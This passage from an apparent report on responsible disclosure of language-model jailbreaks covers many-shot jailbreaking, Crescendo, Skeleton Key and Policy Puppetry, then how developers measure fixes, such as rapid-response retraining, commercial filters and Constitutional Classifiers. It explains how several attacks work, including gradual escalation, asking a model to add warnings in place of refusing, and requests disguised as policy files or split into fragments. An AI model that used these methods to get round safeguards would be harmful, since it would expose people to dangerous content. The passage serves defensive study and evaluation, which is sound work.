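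Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer the most recent explanation in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They tracked the internal states of two small open models as they added harmful examples before the same request. With one example, the state resembled the models' usual response to harmful requests. With 16, it resembled their response to harmless ones, and the states for intermediate numbers of examples fell between the two in order. They argue, using a mathematical approximation, that reading the examples affects a model much like a brief round of training on them. This fits Anthropic's results but doesn't explain why meaningless filler sometimes works too.

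Their defense adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. It substantially reduced the attack's success on both open models and on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The example's position may matter, since examples of refusals had barely helped in 2024 when Anil and colleagues put them at the beginning. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) gives further evidence that position matters. In its tests of other jailbreaks padded with extra text, safety instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) worked well in short prompts but did worse than no instructions at all in long ones. Adjusting the model's internal state at every token remained effective at all lengths.

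None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so they cannot tell us how well those models resist the attack.

### Anthropic's four reasons for publishing

Anthropic's first reason for publishing was that it wanted the jailbreak fixed quickly and thought more researchers would work on the problem if they knew about it. Events over the next two years largely support this reasoning. Meta cited the paper when it described its own fix, OpenAI used the attack as a test, and university researchers proposed defenses that anyone can examine. Private briefings might have been enough for the large companies, but they could hardly have reached everyone who later contributed.

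Anthropic's second reason was that it had already shared the details confidentially and hoped to encourage a culture in which developers and researchers share them openly. The briefing made publication less risky, but it is hard to judge by how much, because Anthropic did not name the companies or academics or give the date of the briefing. It said that it had defenses in place on its own systems, but did not say whether its competitors did. A company in this position could gain from publishing once its own products were safer than its rivals'. Anthropic did at least run most of its tests on its own model and publish the unflattering results. If it meant the process as a model for others, the most useful detail it could have added was how long it waited between the briefing and publication.

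The third reason was that the attack was so simple that someone else would probably find it soon, if they hadn't already. This argument is stronger here than for the suffix attacks, which depended on a search program that others had tried and failed to match. Two groups had already published versions with a few examples, so the remaining step was to use more. Other researchers were scaling up harmless examples at the same time. But the attack's simplicity also meant that a one-paragraph description gave readers most of what they needed to use it. Anthropic therefore couldn't publish the idea while withholding the method, as Wei and colleagues had tried to do with their strongest attacks.

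Finally, Anthropic argued that it was better to deal with such jailbreaks early, because future models might pose truly catastrophic risks even though current ones did not. That was reasonable for Claude 2.0, and the finding about larger models made early work more urgent. But like the argument for publishing the suffix attacks, it holds only while the risks from models remain limited. Anil and colleagues noted that few organizations were yet using such models in areas like defense and health care, and expected that to change quickly. They wrote only that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks "currently outweigh" the risks.

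## Crescendo, Skeleton Key and Policy Puppetry, 2024–2025: named techniques reported to many companies

Nine days after Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, Microsoft announced Crescendo, another jailbreak family that it had reported to competitors. Microsoft announced Skeleton Key in June 2024, and HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, announced Policy Puppetry in April 2025. Each announcement presented a named technique rather than a single prompt that happened to work. Microsoft (2024) defined an AI jailbreak as a technique that can make safeguards fail.

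Crescendo begins with a harmless question and moves toward the harmful request in small steps, each building on the model's last reply. In Skeleton Key, the attacker asks the model to add to its guidelines instead of abandoning them, so that it answers every request and attaches a warning where it would have refused. Policy Puppetry disguises a request as a configuration or policy file, which the model treats as instructions.

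| | Crescendo | Skeleton Key | Policy Puppetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder and date | Microsoft, April 2024 | Microsoft, June 2024 | HiddenLayer, April 2025 |
| Main tests | Ten tasks by hand on seven chat systems; 50 tasks by program on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro | Seven models from six companies | 21 models from eight companies |
| Reported result | 69 of 70 combinations by hand; 98 to 100 percent of tasks by program within ten attempts | All seven complied; no success rates | All 21 complied, three after minor changes; no success rates |
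| Companies notified | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself | "Affected AI vendors," not named | None mentioned |
| Notice before publication | Three months | Some, but no dates given | None mentioned |
| What the public saw | The principle, example conversations and a program that automates the attack | The principle and a screenshot of an example | Complete templates |
| Fixes announced | Filters that read the whole conversation, a separate AI monitor and updates to Copilot | Input filters on Microsoft's cloud service and updates to Copilot | None by AI developers; HiddenLayer recommended its own product |

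### What the finders tested

The Crescendo tests were by far the most thorough. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) first tried the technique by hand, with up to four attempts per task. When a model refused, they usually edited the question and sent it again. In two of the 69 successes, both on Google's Gemini, the model's own safeguards failed, but a filter in the product caught the answer after the model had written it.

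The Microsoft researchers then built a program that uses GPT-4 to read the target's replies and write the next question. They ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks. Against GPT-4, it succeeded in 56.2 percent of attempts and at least once on 49 of the tasks. Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6 percent of attempts and at least once on every task. Many-shot jailbreaking averaged 37.0 and 35.4 percent on the same two models, but the comparison may be unfair to it because the researchers could not generate suitable harmful examples and took theirs from an existing dataset.

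A smaller experiment on Llama 2 suggests why Crescendo works. The researchers took a three-step conversation that ends with the model writing a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured how likely the model was to begin its last answer by agreeing. The likelihood was 99.9 percent after both earlier steps, but 17.3 percent without the first step. When the user's last message named the word indirectly instead of referring to the model's own reply, the likelihood fell below 1 percent. Most of the objectionable content therefore comes from the model, so a filter on the user's messages has little to detect.

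Reporting a recorded Crescendo conversation is also less useful than reporting the technique, because the conversation transfers less reliably between companies' models. Russinovich and colleagues took questions that had succeeded on one model and replayed them on another without adapting them. This worked for most tasks, but less well than a fresh conversation, and for a few tasks it almost never worked. Some of the questions referred to replies that the second model had not given.

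Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* gives less detail. Between April and May 2024, Microsoft tried the technique on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere, with tasks that ranged from explosives to self-harm. Microsoft reports that all the affected models complied fully, but not how many attempts it made. Once the technique had worked, a user could ask for anything directly instead of disguising each request as in Crescendo. GPT-4 resisted unless the attacker could write the system prompt, which most products don't allow. The seven models that complied included GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model.

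HiddenLayer tested the most models but published the least about each. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 models with a "yes" beside each. The template needed "minor adjustments" for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A "yes" could mean that the template worked nearly every time or that it worked once. The list is reasonable evidence that the template transfers between models, since the team developed it against GPT-4o. One of the researchers told TechSpective (*One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards*, 2025) that the team was surprised to find it worked almost everywhere else. The list is much weaker evidence that the template worked reliably across harmful requests.

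### Who knew beforehand, and what the public saw

Russinovich and colleagues say they reported Crescendo to every affected organization and held back publication for three months. They confirmed that the companies had received the reports, sometimes by contacting several people at the same company. They sent handwritten examples along with the program and offered to help with a fix. No company asked for a delay, and one worked with them to improve its filters.

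Sending the program was the best part of this disclosure, because each company could use it to produce as many held-out variants as it needed. However, Russinovich and colleagues give no dates, so the three months may have ended before the paper first appeared online in April 2024 or only before they submitted it to a conference. (They presented it at USENIX Security in 2025.) They also don't name the company that improved its filters. It may have been Microsoft, which was one of the recipients.

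Microsoft says only that it told the affected companies about Skeleton Key before publication. Testing began in April, and ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* dates the announcement to June 26, so the companies had less than three months' notice, and possibly far less. Microsoft had briefly covered the technique in a talk at its Build conference before the announcement, and it doesn't say whether the other companies knew by then.

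HiddenLayer's announcement does not mention telling any company in advance. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* does not mention advance notice either, and it reports no response from the companies. HiddenLayer may still have given notice, but finders who do so normally say so.

HiddenLayer also published the most directly usable text. Its announcement contains a complete template with a gap for the harmful request, the changes needed for the more resistant models, a shorter version, and another version for extracting system prompts. HiddenLayer was right to warn in the same announcement that attackers now have a "point-and-shoot approach" that requires no knowledge of the model, but the template gave its readers that approach. SecurityWeek explained the technique clearly without printing the template.

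Microsoft's two announcements were more careful than HiddenLayer's, since they explain the principles and only the Skeleton Key post adds a screenshot. But Microsoft also put both techniques into PyRIT, its free toolkit for testing AI systems, where anyone could get working versions. The important difference is that Microsoft gave affected developers some time to prepare before the public had the tools, and HiddenLayer apparently did not.

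### Fixes for the prompt and fixes for the technique

Microsoft's fix for Crescendo addressed the technique. Its existing filter checked one message at a time, and no single message in a Crescendo conversation looks dangerous, so Microsoft had the filter check the whole conversation. Microsoft says this "significantly reduced" the attack's effectiveness, even with the same detectors. It also described a separate AI system, trained on examples of attacks, that monitors for them from outside the conversation so that the user's instructions don't influence it.

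Microsoft published no figures comparing results before and after the change. The clearest numbers come from Russinovich and colleagues' tests of defenses that add a reminder about safe behavior to every user message. These defenses lowered Crescendo's success on some of the harder tasks but made little difference on others, such as election misinformation. When the researchers let the program run for longer, its success partly recovered.

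For Skeleton Key, Microsoft says it "addressed the issue" in the models it manages on its Azure cloud service by using Prompt Shields, a filter for incoming prompts. Elsewhere in the announcement, it describes mitigating the impact, which is the safer claim. Microsoft doesn't report testing the filter on reworded versions of the attack, so outsiders can't tell whether it detects the technique or mainly Microsoft's wording of it. The fix also didn't protect downloaded copies of Llama 3.

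HiddenLayer argued that developers could hardly fix Policy Puppetry. Its follow-up, Sestito's *Universal Bypass Discovery* (2025), published five days after the announcement, compared retraining to "whack-a-mole" because suppressing one trick can open the way to another. Retraining can also make the model worse at legitimate tasks, it said. It added that filtering training data had proved infeasible for other unwanted content.

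In a webinar on May 8, according to a listener's notes, *Policy Puppetry* (2025), the company's speakers said that providers could perhaps block specific attacks, but that retraining would take months and a new attack would probably follow immediately. They also said that other projects claiming to detect the technique caught the examples in the announcement, but that attackers could remove much of the file-like structure without losing the effect. If so, those detectors block the published prompts but miss the rest of the family. However, the company competes with those projects, and the notes give no detection rates.

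As with the suffix attacks in 2023, readers' scattered attempts to use the template were poor evidence of whether the companies had fixed anything. In *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one person reported that the template failed on two DeepSeek models and suspected that DeepSeek had already patched it. Another person got it to work on one of those models through a different service, and also seemed to have extracted the system prompt from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the extracted text came out slightly different each time, so the model may have invented it.

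### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Crescendo has the best record of later testing, partly because Microsoft released the program. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used PyRIT to run it against a model with "circuit breakers," training that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers. Earlier research had found that this defense cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to an average of 3.8 percent, but 54.2 percent of the automated Crescendo attempts still counted as successes. The automatic scorer did not always agree with the researchers' own definition of success, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a scoring problem is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

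Close variants can also work better than the original. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Crescendo with four other multi-turn attacks, then combined the strongest parts of Crescendo and one of the others, X-Teaming. The combination did better than both originals on 19 of 21 models. A company that tested a fix only against Microsoft's original program would therefore have underestimated its exposure to a close variant.

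A jailbreak in a multi-turn test doesn't necessarily show that the extra turns caused it. *ADVERSA* (March 2026), a much smaller test, used an attacking model in 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the conversations produced a jailbreak, but three of those jailbreaks came in the first round, before the attacker could have escalated gradually.

The evidence on Policy Puppetry is less direct. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, used HiddenLayer's published template as a baseline for new attacks, mainly on OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Other studies cover the techniques it combines. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzes a testing challenge in which participants used role play or fiction in 51 percent of adversarial dialogues. Encoded requests had the lowest success rate of the seven families of techniques, at 9.4 percent.

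Fixed templates now rarely work against some leading models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried a set of templates, including encodings and role play, almost 47,000 times on each of two Claude models. They succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Fable 5. Programs that rewrote their prompts after seeing the model's responses succeeded in roughly 5 to 9 percent. Franco did not test Policy Puppetry, but the results suggest that an attacker would now gain far less from reusing the text HiddenLayer published in 2025 than from adapting the idea behind it to the target.

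*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published in October, had less encouraging results. Attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, down from 19.8 in an earlier version of the benchmark. Attacks using stories or templates still worked. Attacks using encodings did poorly, but this may be because the models failed to decode them.

Protection can also weaken from one release to the next. In Franco's tests, rewriting a request once to make it more persuasive succeeded 0.42 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63 percent on its successor, Fable 5.1. A different model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, a company that has blocked a technique in one model has good reason to test it again in the next.

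No one seems to have published a comparable retest of Skeleton Key under that name. Microsoft's statement remains the main evidence that anyone fixed it.

### What a name does

A name makes a technique easier for many companies to discuss and test. *PICO* (2025), a paper on defenses from the same month as HiddenLayer's announcement, has a section on defending against Policy Puppetry. Zhang and colleagues could compare Crescendo with related techniques two years later because people knew roughly what the name meant.

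Naming has become common in the security industry. For example, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave the name *Bad Likert Judge* to a technique that asks a model to rate harmful answers and then write examples of them. New names can make it look as if there are more separate problems than there are. Zhang and colleagues describe several multi-turn attacks as different uses of the same mechanism, the model's ability to build on earlier conversation. One of these attacks is called Foot-In-The-Door, and Russinovich and colleagues had compared another, Crescendo, to the psychological tactic of that name. When Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks with equal resources and the same judge, the ranking changed substantially, because some attacks had looked better partly as a result of having more resources or a more lenient judge.

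Critics on Hacker News made a similar complaint about Policy Puppetry, which one of them called a variant of the old trick of asking a chatbot to pretend to be someone else. The complaint is partly right, since HiddenLayer itself described role play as well known, and encoding was not new either. The company claimed the imitation of a policy file as its own idea, and its staff said in the webinar that this worked without role play or encoding. The announcement includes an example that uses neither, in which a medical chatbot ignores its operator's ban on giving medical advice. But HiddenLayer did not publish success rates for the template with each element removed, although Wei and colleagues had published such comparisons for some techniques in 2023. Readers therefore can't tell how much imitating a policy file contributed to the results on all 21 models.

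The medical chatbot also shows how one name can cover several problems. HiddenLayer uses "Policy Puppetry" for bypassing a model's safety training, overriding an operator's instructions and extracting a system prompt. PICO treats it mainly as prompt injection. Better safety training might stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon but not from ignoring an operator's rules about medical advice. Hong and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by classifying requests disguised as code or markup separately from requests hidden inside a story.

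Names also sometimes change, which makes the techniques harder to catalogue. Microsoft first presented Skeleton Key as "Master Key," and HiddenLayer's follow-up refers to "Prompt Puppetry."

The name of a technique is most useful when the finder also explains what someone can change without breaking the attack. By that standard, HiddenLayer's most helpful disclosure was the list of misconceptions in its webinar, which explained that Policy Puppetry needs no encoding, role play or valid file format. Developers can use the list to decide which variants to test, and it would have been just as informative without the template.

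### Finders who sell defenses

Both companies recommended their own products. In its announcements, Microsoft pointed customers to Azure AI Content Safety, which includes Prompt Shields. HiddenLayer concluded in its announcement that models cannot monitor themselves and need additional tools such as HiddenLayer's platform. One Hacker News reader called that announcement an "advertorial." In the follow-up, HiddenLayer invited readers to request a demonstration. Its chief executive told TechSpective that businesses and governments urgently needed "dedicated AI security solutions."

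Anyone could try HiddenLayer's template, and some people got it to work, so the company's commercial interest matters more for claims that readers could not check as easily. HiddenLayer sells external monitoring and benefits if customers believe that developers can't fix their own models. It supported that claim with arguments rather than a test of an attempted fix. It also showed its platform detecting the attack but did not publish how many unfamiliar variants the platform caught or how many harmless prompts it blocked by mistake.

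Microsoft's own products were vulnerable, so it had reason to present the problem as already under control for its customers, but also as serious enough to justify buying a filter. Unlike HiddenLayer, it published a detailed study of one of its attacks, Crescendo, including results on competitors' models and a program that others could use to check them. It did not do the same for its fixes, so researchers could measure how well Crescendo worked but had to take Microsoft's word for how well the new filters stopped it.

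## Whether a few examples are enough to block a family

Microsoft did not publish success rates from before and after the fix for its Crescendo filters, but such rates are not hard to produce. A developer that receives a few prompts from a family can measure them, as long as it sets aside some members of the family and doesn't use them to build the fix.

### How to measure what a fix covers

The developer takes four measurements before and after the fix. Three are the attack success rates on the reported prompts, held-out variants and other families. The fourth is the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses. This share is worth measuring separately for everyday requests and for harmless requests written in the same style as the attack. Here are some invented results.

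| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, reported prompts | 80% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, held-out variants | 80% | 40% |
| Attack success rate, other families | 60% | 58% |
| Everyday harmless requests refused | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless requests in the attack's style refused | 2% | 20% |

A simple measure of coverage is

coverage = 1 − (success rate after ÷ success rate before)

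By this measure, the fix removed 100 percent of the reported prompts and 50 percent of the held-out variants, but did almost nothing about other families. The last row suggests that the system has partly learned to refuse the style, whatever the user is asking for.

Blocking half of a family also protects people less than it sounds. Suppose the fix lowers each variant's chance of working from 80 to 40 percent, and an attacker tries five variants. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works falls only from 99.97 percent to 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵). The true figure would probably be lower, because a request that fails with one variant may fail with all of them. Under the same assumptions, to limit the attacker's chance to 10 percent, the developer would have to cut the success rate on held-out variants to about 2 percent, which means coverage of about 97 percent.

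The number of held-out variants matters too. If none of 50 variants works, the true success rate could still be almost 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. How much the variants differ from the reported prompts also matters. A variant that only swaps in another harmful request tests whether the developer has blocked the template, while one that changes the format, language or length is a better test of whether the developer has blocked the technique.

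### One example and a thousand variants

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran most of this experiment. They doubted that anyone would soon build a defense that resists every jailbreak, so they proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each class after seeing a handful of examples. They tested the idea on six techniques, including many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Skeleton Key, and on a variant of each that the defenses had never seen. The unseen variant of Crescendo, for instance, also encoded the user's messages. A version of Meta's Llama Guard screened prompts to the target models, which were GPT-4o and two small open models, all now old.

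The important step was turning one successful jailbreak into many examples. The researchers had a language model summarize the jailbreak's strategy, then write a new prompt that used the same strategy for a different harmful request. They made about 1,000 attempts per technique and used the results, along with harmless prompts, to build five defenses.

Retraining the filter on these prompts worked best. After the researchers had seen one example of each technique, retraining cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6 percent on new prompts of the same kind and 93.6 percent on the unseen variants. If an attack had worked 80 percent of the time before, a 93.6 percent cut would leave it working about 5 percent of the time, and an attacker with five independent tries would get through at least once about 23 percent of the time.

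Another defense looked for patterns in the text, using a more elaborate version of the rule that Kolter suspected companies of using against suffixes in 2023. It also did well on new prompts of the same kind, cutting their success more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on unseen variants than the other defense did. Testing only new prompts of the same kind would have understated the difference between the two defenses.

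Peng and colleagues also checked whether the generated prompts caused the improvement. When they retrained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded 12 percent of the time on average across both sets of tests. With the generated prompts, the rate fell to about 1.3 percent. They kept the amount of training data the same, so the gain came from the variety of the prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery's varied speaker labels later helped against many-shot jailbreaking in the same way.

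These results are impressive for six examples, but the researchers trained each defense on all six techniques at once and tested it on the same six, so they didn't measure the effect on a seventh. The retrained filter barely increased refusals of harmless prompts, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations, which Peng and colleagues thought had probably helped. Testing on ordinary conversations also gives little evidence of how often the filter would refuse harmless requests that resemble an attack.

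Some of the unseen variants may also have been easy to block. The many-shot jailbreaking variant just used more examples, which had been enough to overcome Anthropic's earlier safety training. But the filter could process only 8,192 tokens, and the researchers cut the middle out of anything longer, so a very long prompt may have ended up much like a shorter one.

Some of the generator's prompts also dropped the harmful request, including one for Skeleton Key that ended by asking for a household warning device. A developer who trains a filter on such prompts without checking them may teach it to block harmless requests.

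Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak in time, so Peng and colleagues recommended monitoring, responsible disclosure and bounty programs. They thought it would work best where an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious harm, because the developer has a chance to step in. It is a poor main defense where a single answer could be disastrous.

### From a benchmark to a commercial filter

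Direct training may be enough to block a narrow family. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 other requests. They concluded that this was a feasible defense against past-tense rewording, but the model wrongly refused requests more often as they raised the share of refusals in the training data.

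*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest evidence from a working product, a safety filter for language models sold by the Chinese technology company Sangfor. For each new jailbreak technique, Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples and a description. Language models then infer the rules the technique uses to disguise requests and apply them to harmful and harmless requests, producing about 4,000 training samples. A fix takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's older manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

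Ming and colleagues tested each fix on examples from real traffic that they had kept out of training. For each technique, they also built a second test set from an attack published by other researchers, which helps avoid choosing variants too close to the training data. They measured the filter's performance with an F1 score from 0 to 100, which falls when the filter misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

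The first fix was for harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese.

| Test set | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| The same technique, from Sangfor's traffic | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| The same technique, from a published attack | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Mathematical disguises, from Sangfor's traffic | 58.0 | 57.4 |
| Mathematical disguises, from a published attack | 71.5 | 78.2 |

The fix covered the technique well beyond Sangfor's own examples. It helped a little with one version of an unrelated technique, mathematical disguises, and not at all with the other. The company later had to fix mathematical disguises separately, which raised the scores for the two versions to 97.0 and 92.4.

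A later fix for role play shows why the test should include harmless requests. The original filter caught 97.4 percent of harmful role-play prompts, so a test using only attacks would have suggested that the family was covered. But the filter also blocked 66.9 percent of harmless role play. After the fix, it caught 97.7 percent of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7 percent of the harmless ones. Sangfor's training data included harmless requests in the same disguise as the harmful ones, so the filter could not simply learn to block the disguise. Claude v1.3 also seems to have had the problem of blocking harmless role play in 2023.

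Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, some of them jailbreak techniques and others new kinds of harmful content. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples write such languages badly. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it could not yet learn a multi-turn family like Crescendo. The test sets did not change in response to the fixes, whereas a determined attacker would adapt.

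Families keep changing after a fix. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks from 2023, mostly handwritten templates shared online. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own labels, instead of new human ones, reduced the share it missed to 0.3 percent over the whole period, with false alarms on 0.1 percent of harmless prompts.

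This worked because the templates changed gradually. It fails with a completely new kind of attack, because a detector that labels the new prompts harmless then trains on those wrong labels. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second tool that separates a suspected jailbreak template from the request it carries, combines the template with other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. This tool missed more jailbreaks overall than the first detector but was better at finding unfamiliar ones, including adversarial suffixes. It needs no examples of the family because it checks directly whether the text works as a template.

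*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also starts by looking for unfamiliar prompts. The paper reports that an existing filter stopped as few as 12 percent of attacks when the jailbreak was missing from its training data. The new filter, which treats unfamiliar prompts as possible jailbreaks and learns from them, stopped all of the attacks after a median of two updates. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's data, it never adapted to two new categories of misinformation, because those requests used ordinary language and didn't look unusual.

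### Screening for harmful content

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from rules about content instead of examples of attacks, so in principle the developer doesn't need an example from a family to block it.

Known attacks still help. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased their training examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers generally improved as the researchers added more of these transformations. The harder part of their test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts that relied only on transformations missing from the training data. Some of these attempts were entirely new, and others specifically targeted classifiers. The system refused over 95 percent of them, which is evidence about other families that Peng and colleagues had not tested.

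*AttentionSwitch* (November 2026) gives more evidence that a defense can learn about harmful content without seeing jailbreaks. The defense rejected 96.4 percent of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6 percent when handwritten jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes were added to the training data. Both versions allowed about 98 percent of benign requests but failed about 10 percent of the time on a separate test for excessive refusals.

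Constitutional Classifiers faced a harder test when people could choose their own attacks. In Anthropic's first bounty program, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would get a model guarded by a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype was too strict to use, because it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The improved version raised the refusal rate there by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

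The most successful participants mostly reworded the questions to sound innocent, or got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the details on the grader's list, rather than using well-known jailbreaks such as many-shot prompts. Sharma and colleagues thought many of the answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. A test of coverage can therefore overstate the danger if the grader rewards length.

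In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version limited to chemical weapons to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's announcement of the results, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had what Anthropic considered a borderline case.

Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration. It said that in normal use it would watch for people who repeatedly triggered them and could update them when it found a weakness. The two approaches work well together because a content classifier makes a working jailbreak slow to find and creates a trail of blocked attempts, which gives the developer time to collect examples and retrain.

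### Removing the weakness that a family depends on

The first Constitutional Classifiers checked requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that exploited this. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer text and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless without the question.

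Anthropic built a new classifier instead of retraining the old ones on examples of both kinds of disguise. The new classifier reads the request and the answer together, which makes both kinds easier to spot. Later versions used a first check that took little compute to decide which conversations needed a closer look. In the final version, that check used the model's internal state. The table compares the systems. A jailbreak counts as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

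| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

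The final version did best over its 1,700 hours of testing, but the numbers are too small to rank the last three systems. Testers would have expected to find one or two high-risk jailbreaks in that many attempts at the previous version's rate, and about four at the first system's rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some tests, and the systems protected different models.

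The time testers needed gives some further support for reading both sides of an exchange together. They found four universal jailbreaks for the first system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one for the classifier that reads the whole exchange, after 100 hours. The clearest gain is in computing overhead, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports as about 1 percent for the final version, down from 23.7 percent for the 2025 classifiers.

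Even the attacks that beat the first system made the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. An attacker may therefore get an answer that is wrong. The researchers also took the difference between the two attacks as a sign that someone could find a version that reduces accuracy less.

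Anthropic had already described a change of this kind in September 2025, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. American and British government testers had found, for example, that certain false annotations in a prompt could get past its classifiers entirely, and Anthropic says it patched those weaknesses. The testers had also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations to avoid detection. In that case, Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to address the "underlying vulnerability class" instead of patching the one exploit.

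A developer should respond to a family this way if it can. The post doesn't describe the new structure, though it may include the classifier that reads both sides of a conversation, which Anthropic presented four months later. The post also doesn't give success rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the class it covered. According to the post, the testers found such a sophisticated attack with the help of unprotected models, details of the safeguards and the classifiers' scores, all provided by Anthropic. Most outside finders never get that access.

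A classifier that screens by content can recognize a topic through any disguise and still be unable to determine whether to block the request. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that beneficial and harmful uses of AI in biology are often hard to tell apart, because research on a treatment sometimes requires scientists to make the dangerous compound behind the disease.

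### Testing against people who adapt

Held-out variants don't test whether an attacker can study the fix and work around it, because they exist before the fix. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, attackers who adapted to each of 12 published defenses broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the defenses had blocked nearly every attack in their original tests.

Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12, and their bounty programs already let people adapt their attacks. But the result gives good reason to doubt the 93.6 percent that Peng and colleagues measured on unseen variants, because nobody designed those variants to beat the retrained filter. Franco's 2026 tests on Claude showed a similar gap between fixed templates and programs that adapted their prompts.

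A developer should therefore add another row to the table for the success rate of attackers who know about the fix and try to get around it. The developer should also record how many hours and attempts they used, because the rate means little without them. A fix that increases the time an attacker needs from one hour to a hundred can be worthwhile even if the attacker eventually succeeds, particularly when the developer is watching for repeated failures.

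Automated attacks make the hours harder to interpret. The government testers built a system that started with a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal. A person who needs 30 hours to beat a defense by hand may need to spend much less time with such a system.

### Which families each kind of fix covers

Blocking exact text or simple patterns catches individual prompts and close copies of a template. It is quick and can stop people who paste in a published prompt, so it makes sense as a first response, but it does little against anyone who understands the technique.

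Retraining a filter on generated variants works when a language model can recognize a family's idea in a few examples and imitate it. One example can then be enough to block most of the family, and thirty with a good description can be enough for a commercial product. The method is weaker when the generator can't write convincing members of the family, as with Sangfor's low-resource language. It may also miss variants that change something all the examples had in common. If every example of Policy Puppetry looked like a configuration file, the filter might not recognize the versions that HiddenLayer said work without that format.

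Content classifiers can cover many families at once, including some that nobody has reported, but only for the subjects in their rules. They work best for subjects such as chemical weapons, where a developer can describe the forbidden content fairly precisely. They would not have helped the medical chatbot in HiddenLayer's example, because medical advice may be harmless in itself.

A structural change protects only against families of attacks that depend on the gap it closes. Checking the request and answer together helps against disguises that work only when a classifier checks one of them, and filtering whole conversations helped Microsoft against Crescendo for much the same reason. A developer can make such a change after a single report if the report makes the gap clear.

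An automatic method for finding jailbreaks is the hardest to cover with examples, because an attacker can rerun it against the new defense. Retraining on the method's output may still be worthwhile if it makes the next search slower or more expensive, but the developer has to repeat the search to learn whether it does.

A single percentage may not show whether a company has blocked a whole family of techniques or only prompts close to the reported ones. For example, Anthropic says that its 2026 classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks the specific technique in one report in over 99 percent of cases. The significance of that figure depends on how much those cases differed from the prompts in the report.

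## Identifiers and catalogue records for jailbreak families

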